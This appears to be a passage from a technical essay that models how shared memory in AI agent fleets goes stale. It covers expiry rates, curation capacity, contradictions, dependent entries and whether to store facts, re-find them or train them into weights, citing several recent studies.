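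aN − δV

The number of valid entries in shared memory, V, stops growing when losses equal additions, at V = aN/δ, where N is the number of agents, a is the number of entries each agent adds per day, and δ is the fraction of valid entries that expire per day. If 1,000 agents each add one entry every two days (a = 0.5) and half of all entries expire within 180 days (δ = 0.00385), the fleet adds 500 entries a day and its valid entries level off at about 130,000.

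If nobody deletes anything, the store keeps growing. After two years it holds 365,000 entries, and about a third are valid. After four years, 18% are valid. But the number of valid entries would level off at 260,000 for a fleet of 2,000 agents, so in this version of the model a larger fleet always has more valid entries.

### What curators can maintain

Now add curators that find expired entries and replace them with current ones. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how often to check when the items are copies of web pages. If pages change at random and a program revisits each one at regular intervals, the average share of copies that are up to date is

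(1 − e^(−r))/r

where r is the number of changes expected between two visits. When r is small, the stale share is about r/2, because a page that changes between visits does so halfway through on average. Keeping the stale share of a store near s therefore takes about

Kδ/(2s)

checks a day, where K is the number of entries. For a stale share of 5%, each entry needs a check every 26 days. If all 1,000 agents did nothing else and each made 100 checks a day, they could maintain about 2.6 million entries. With a tenth of its time, the fleet could maintain 260,000, twice the level it would reach without curators.

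Upkeep grows as long as the store does. At 500 new entries a day, checking takes 7% of the fleet's capacity after one year, 14% after two and 70% after ten. A larger fleet doesn't change these percentages, because it adds and checks entries proportionally faster.

Checking entries at random instead of in a fixed rotation almost doubles the share of stale entries for the same effort. Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that entries that change more often sometimes should not be checked more often, because a check on an entry that will change again within the hour keeps it accurate for less than an hour.

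If software can reliably tell curators when a source has changed, they need only Kδ checks a day, and the whole fleet could maintain about 26 million entries. Real notices are less reliable, a problem that *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) addresses for web pages. If notices miss a tenth of changes and half the notices are false alarms, curators also need regular checks to catch the missed changes, and the maximum falls to about 9 million entries.

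If agents check an entry only when they are about to use it, upkeep doesn't depend on the size of the store. If 1,000 agents each use 20 entries a day, they make 20,000 checks a day whether the store holds 100,000 entries or 10 million. GitHub chose this method for Copilot and reports that a check takes a few simple reads and adds no significant delay. In the model, checking at the time of use takes less work than regular checks once the store exceeds about 520,000 entries. Checking at the time of use also catches nearly all stale entries before an agent acts on them, though the agent then has to find the new answer itself.

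### How long real entries last

The 180-day half-life is a guess, but one large study has measured how quickly text written for agents goes out of date. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined context files, which developers write to tell coding agents how a project is organized. They tracked 44,732 statements that named a real file or folder, such as "HTTP handlers are in src/server/routes", and recorded when someone removed that path.

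Statements went stale at a rate of 0.99 per 100 statement-months, or about 1% a month. If that rate stayed constant, half of the statements would go stale in almost six years. The model's fleet would then level off at 1.5 million valid entries instead of 130,000, and its curators could maintain about twelve times as many entries as before.

The rate probably isn't constant, though. Where the researchers knew the date of removal, 59% of the stale statements had gone stale within a month of being written, perhaps because developers were still reorganizing the code. But they followed a typical statement for only 1.7 months, so most had little time to go stale later. File locations may also be unusually stable, since a folder can keep its name while everything the file says about the folder's contents becomes false.

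People or their agents fixed 61% of the stale statements, mostly in the same commit (a recorded set of code changes) that moved the code. The rest had been stale for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Ghimire and Damian conclude that a stale statement usually gets fixed along with the change or not at all. Even so, only about 1% of the statements in the files were stale at the end, far below the model's 5%.

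The study also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts. At least 33 were already broken when they were written, while only four held at first and were broken later. Many described the design a team wanted. The model covers only entries that start out true, so it leaves out the larger problem for these rules, which was that they were broken from the start.

Other figures are less useful for estimating δ. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a consistency checker found outdated references to code in 23% of 356 projects, but this figure doesn't show how many references were outdated in each project. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for long-running agents, halves the confidence score of a fact every 30 days by default. This rate and GitHub's 28-day limit on unused entries are design choices rather than measurements of decay.

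A single half-life is also a simplification. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a patient's record, in which a blood pressure reading soon goes out of date but a genetic mutation stays relevant for more than ten years. When a system gave every fact the same 90-day shelf life, it ranked old blood pressure readings above the mutation.

Such differences raise the number of valid entries at which a store levels off. Suppose 450 of the fleet's 500 daily entries have a half-life of 30 days, and the other 50 have a half-life of ten years. With the average rate of expiry, the model gives about 24,000 valid entries. The store would eventually hold about 283,000, and 93% of them would be the long-lived kind. This would take decades, but a fleet with even a small supply of lasting facts can build up far more knowledge than its average rate of loss suggests.

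### When knowledge speeds up learning

So far the agents have learned at a constant rate, however much they already know. If existing knowledge makes further learning faster, in proportion to the number of valid entries, the daily change becomes

aN + gV − δV

where g is the number of extra entries a day that each valid entry makes possible. Growth compounds if g is greater than δ. With a 180-day half-life, existing knowledge must produce new entries fast enough to double the store in less than 180 days if nothing expired. Curators make this easier. If they replace nine out of ten expired entries, g needs to be only a tenth as large.

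But the thousandth fact about a database probably speeds up learning less than the tenth did. Suppose the fleet learns cV^β entries a day, where c is a constant and β is less than 1. Decay then sets a ceiling at

V = (c/δ)^(1/(1−β))

Halving the rate of loss doubles the ceiling if β is 0, when existing knowledge doesn't help with new discoveries, and quadruples it if β is 0.5. So good curation raises the ceiling more for a fleet whose discoveries build on each other, even if it never removes the ceiling.

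No study cited so far measures g or β for a working fleet. To measure them, a study would have to give similar fleets stores of different sizes and count the useful new entries each fleet produced.

### When agents make entries expire faster

The lasting-brake view is strongest if the fleet's own work changes the things its entries describe. Suppose the rate of expiry is

δ = δ₀ + κN

where δ₀ is the rate without the fleet and κ is the amount each agent adds to it. Without curators, the number of valid entries levels off at aN/(δ₀ + κN), which approaches a/κ as the fleet grows. The table assumes that 1,000 agents double the original rate of expiry.

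| Agents | Half-life of an entry | Valid entries if the half-life stayed at 180 days | Valid entries with faster change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 164 days | 13,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 90 days | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| 10,000 | 16 days | 1.3 million | 118,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 days | 13 million | 129,000 |

Increasing the fleet from 10,000 agents to 100,000 adds only about 11,000 valid entries. At the limit of 130,000 valid entries, each agent makes half an entry obsolete per day, as many as it adds. Regular checks raise this limit but don't remove it. Even if every agent spent all its time checking, a fleet of any size could keep at most about 2.6 million entries with 5% of them stale.

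This is the closest thing in the model to a lasting limit on what a fleet can know, but it holds only if every new agent disturbs the same surroundings. If an operator expands from one retailer to ten, with 1,000 agents and a separate database at each, the agents at one retailer don't make entries about the others expire. Each database has its own ceiling, so the total amount the fleet can know keeps growing with the number of retailers.

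The ceiling is a serious problem only when agents can't tell which entries their work has made obsolete. Otherwise they can correct those entries, and at half an entry a day each, this takes very little time.

It is still unclear whether agents make entries expire faster. The closest evidence is about how long code lasts before somebody changes it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. At any given time, lines written by agents were 11% more likely to be changed or removed than lines written by people, but the uncertainty ranged from 15% less likely to 45% more likely.

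In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much such results depend on the method. They analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that its code was changed sooner. Only three still suggested this after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

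These studies compare agents' code with people's code, but κ depends on whether existing code changes sooner in projects with more agents, whoever wrote it. Agents could also write a lot of new code without making entries about old code go out of date sooner.

Xia and Miller come closer to this by following whole projects from month to month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. Corrections can make entries obsolete, but a larger share of corrections doesn't necessarily mean more change overall.

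*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports a similar problem in software projects. Those that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, ended up with more complex code, which slowed later development. The study estimates that a roughly threefold increase in complexity would cancel the speed gained from the tool. This finding is about code, but a fleet that fills its shared memory quickly and carelessly could face a similar maintenance burden.

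### Contradictions and dependent entries

The model assumes a curator can check each entry separately, but finding contradictions requires comparing entries with each other, and 130,000 entries form about 8.4 billion pairs. Comparing only each day's 500 new entries with all the existing ones would take 65 million comparisons, 650 times the modeled fleet's entire capacity.

*SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026), a design for company-wide agent memory, points out that the expected number of contradictions grows with the square of the store's size if every pair of entries is equally likely to conflict. Doubling the store would then produce four times as many. This estimate is probably too high for a store that grows by covering new subjects, because entries about warehouse shifts are unlikely to contradict entries about tax. The paper proposes checking only along recorded links, so the work grows in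 proportion to the number of links. Conflict keys also reduce the work, since a new entry about the price column needs comparing only with others about that column.

Some contradictions involve more than two entries. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests agents on 700 memos that contain 15 conflicting claims. One conflict involves three memos: Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, she is assigned to Monday at 9 a.m., and the course's teacher is assigned to Friday at 2 p.m. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Checking every group of three in a large store is impractical, but an agent can read the memos once, build a table of people, courses and times, and check the table for conflicts.

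The model's rate of loss is too low when entries depend on other entries. If a conclusion holds only when five facts are all true, and each fact has a half-life of 180 days, the conclusion has a half-life of 36 days.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such chains with simulated histories in which an agent verified software and later had to decide whether to publish it. For example, a library might depend on a model signed with a particular key, and weeks later a notice would revoke the key without mentioning the library. Agents with ordinary memory, which stores facts separately, published 62% of the items that no longer passed verification because a dependency had failed.

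The researchers' own system, Tether, records what each result depends on when an agent stores it. If any of those dependencies later fails, Tether stops presenting the result as valid. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of the failing items and needed 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Treating every stored result as invalid after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

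Recording dependencies can therefore reduce upkeep, but only if the system captures them. When the histories mentioned dependencies and results in separate sessions, agents using Tether published 9% to 22% of the failing items.

When no such record exists, a model can try to work out the dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, a system that checks whether one entry would still hold if another were false. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per test case, compared with 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for the researchers' version of CUPMem, the prototype from the *STALE* benchmark. These figures cover the whole case and come from only 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves.

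They still give a rough idea of how much time and how many tokens a difficult check takes. At StateGraph's rate, an agent would need about two and a half hours and 1.25 million tokens for 100 checks. An agent could therefore easily do the model's 100 checks a day if each meant reading three lines of code, but would need far more time and tokens if each meant reasoning about consequences.

### What one more entry is worth

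Upkeep could also outgrow value because each new entry helps less than the last. In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposed a Memory Scaling Law that relates an agent's errors to four resources:

- *Experience* is how much the agent has encountered.
- *Capacity* is how much the store can hold.
- The *read budget* is how much the agent can read for each task.
- The *write and maintenance budget* is the computing available for extracting, indexing, revising and consolidating entries.

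The law says that the scarcest resource determines most of the avoidable error:

ε* − ε∞ ≈ max(a_j x_j^(−α_j))

Here ε* is the lowest error rate achievable with given resources, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. For each resource j, x_j is the amount available relative to a reference amount, a_j is a constant, and α_j measures how quickly more of that resource reduces error. If α_j is 0.5, quadrupling the scarcest resource halves the avoidable error. Another resource may then become the scarcest, in which case adding more of the first would no longer help much.

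The paper presents this as a hypothesis. It assumes that the kinds of experience and tasks stay fairly stable, so it has no separate term for how quickly entries expire. Dealing with expired entries therefore has to use some of the effort available for maintenance.

The law expresses whether upkeep outgrows the store in terms of two exponents, α_E for experience and α_U for maintenance. To keep maintenance from becoming the bottleneck, its budget has to grow in proportion to experience raised to the power α_E/α_U. If the exponents are equal, doubling experience requires twice the maintenance. If α_E is 0.5 and α_U is 0.25, doubling experience requires four times the maintenance. The paper's experiments vary storage and reading, and don't estimate α_U.

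Those experiments support the idea that resources limit each other. On one set of questions about long conversations, letting the model read four times as much text raised its score by 0.9 points when the store kept an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when the store kept all of it.

Adding experience can also make a memory store worse well before it is full. The researchers tested Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations, on a fixed set of 50 questions. Compared with no accumulated memory, memory raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 training conversations but lowered it by 13.9 points after 256. The store was less than half full, so the drop is hard to explain by a shortage of space. Periodic consolidation made the store smaller, but memory still didn't raise the score. The questions stayed the same, so expired facts are an unlikely cause. The test covered one system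 with one fairly small model, so it can't establish a general rule.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found a milder pattern. Once the memory store passed a moderate size, adding lessons helped very little, while retrieval took more and more resources.

One explanation for diminishing returns is that agents use a few entries constantly and most of them rarely. Suppose agents need the nth most popular entry with a frequency proportional to n^(−1.5), and the store keeps the most popular ones. Quadrupling its size then halves the share of needs it can't meet. A store that meets 90% of needs would have to be four times as large to meet 95%, and 16 times as large to meet 97.5%. If each entry is checked on a regular schedule, upkeep would rise by the same factors.

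An operator can keep the store's total upkeep below its total value by dropping entries that cost more to check than they save. In the model, an entry needs about 14 checks a year. If a check costs a cent, an entry that saves a 50-cent investigation once a year is worth keeping. One that saves it every five years is not, because it costs 14 cents a year and saves only 10. But it is hard to predict which entries agents will need, as with the write-before-query barrier.

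### Finding facts again, or training them in

Some facts don't need to be in the store because agents can find them again. Suppose finding a fact costs 50 cents, writing it down costs 90 cents, and later reading and checking it costs 5 cents. Each use saves 45 cents, so the entry pays for itself after two uses. An entry with a 180-day half-life lasts 260 days on average, so agents must use it about once every four months to break even. If the half-life is one day, they must use it more than once a day. A fleet can therefore leave the fastest-changing facts out of its store, which also lowers the average rate at which stored entries expire.

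Agents that don't store facts have to find them again, which can be expensive. The database agents tested by Suresh and colleagues cost about twice as much to run without memory and answered far fewer questions correctly. But facts that agents can easily find may not be worth storing. Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which context files made coding agents faster, and others in which the files raised costs with little or no gain in success.

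Storing directions to a fact is often better than storing the fact itself. The note "Look up the currency unit in the products table's definition" would have still worked after the retailer's migration. Directions don't help with the reason behind an old decision if nobody recorded it elsewhere, or with the outcome of an experiment that took a week. Better models will make many facts easier to find again, but those facts will still need to exist somewhere.

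An operator can also train stable lessons into the model's weights, so that agents don't have to retrieve them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends testing lessons in the store first, training in only those that prove reliable, and keeping fast-changing facts out of the weights. The weights should have enough room. The paper cites an estimate that a model can hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the model fleet's 130,000 entries would need only 65 million parameters if each entry contained 1,000 bits, and large models have many billions.

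Changing the weights safely is harder. In studies the paper reviews, one method damaged models after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits made one after another. Another failed after about 1,400 successive edits but could make 10,000 at once. A fleet that adds 500 entries a day would reach those limits within days if it edited the weights for each entry, so it would do better to collect lessons and train the model on them together.

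Training also reduces upkeep less than it reduces the size of the store. In the earlier example with two kinds of entry, the long-lived ones eventually make up 93% of the valid store, so moving them into the weights would make it much smaller and easier to search. But once the store has levelled off, entries of each kind expire as fast as agents add them. Short-lived entries therefore account for 450 of the 500 that expire each day, so curators would still have nine tenths of their work to do.

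Even stable lessons sometimes change, and a lesson trained into the weights can't be revoked the way an entry in shared memory can. If the retailer trained its agents to deduct vouchers after tax and later changed that policy, it would have to keep a correction in shared memory until the next round of training, and the agents would have to follow the correction over what they had learned in training.
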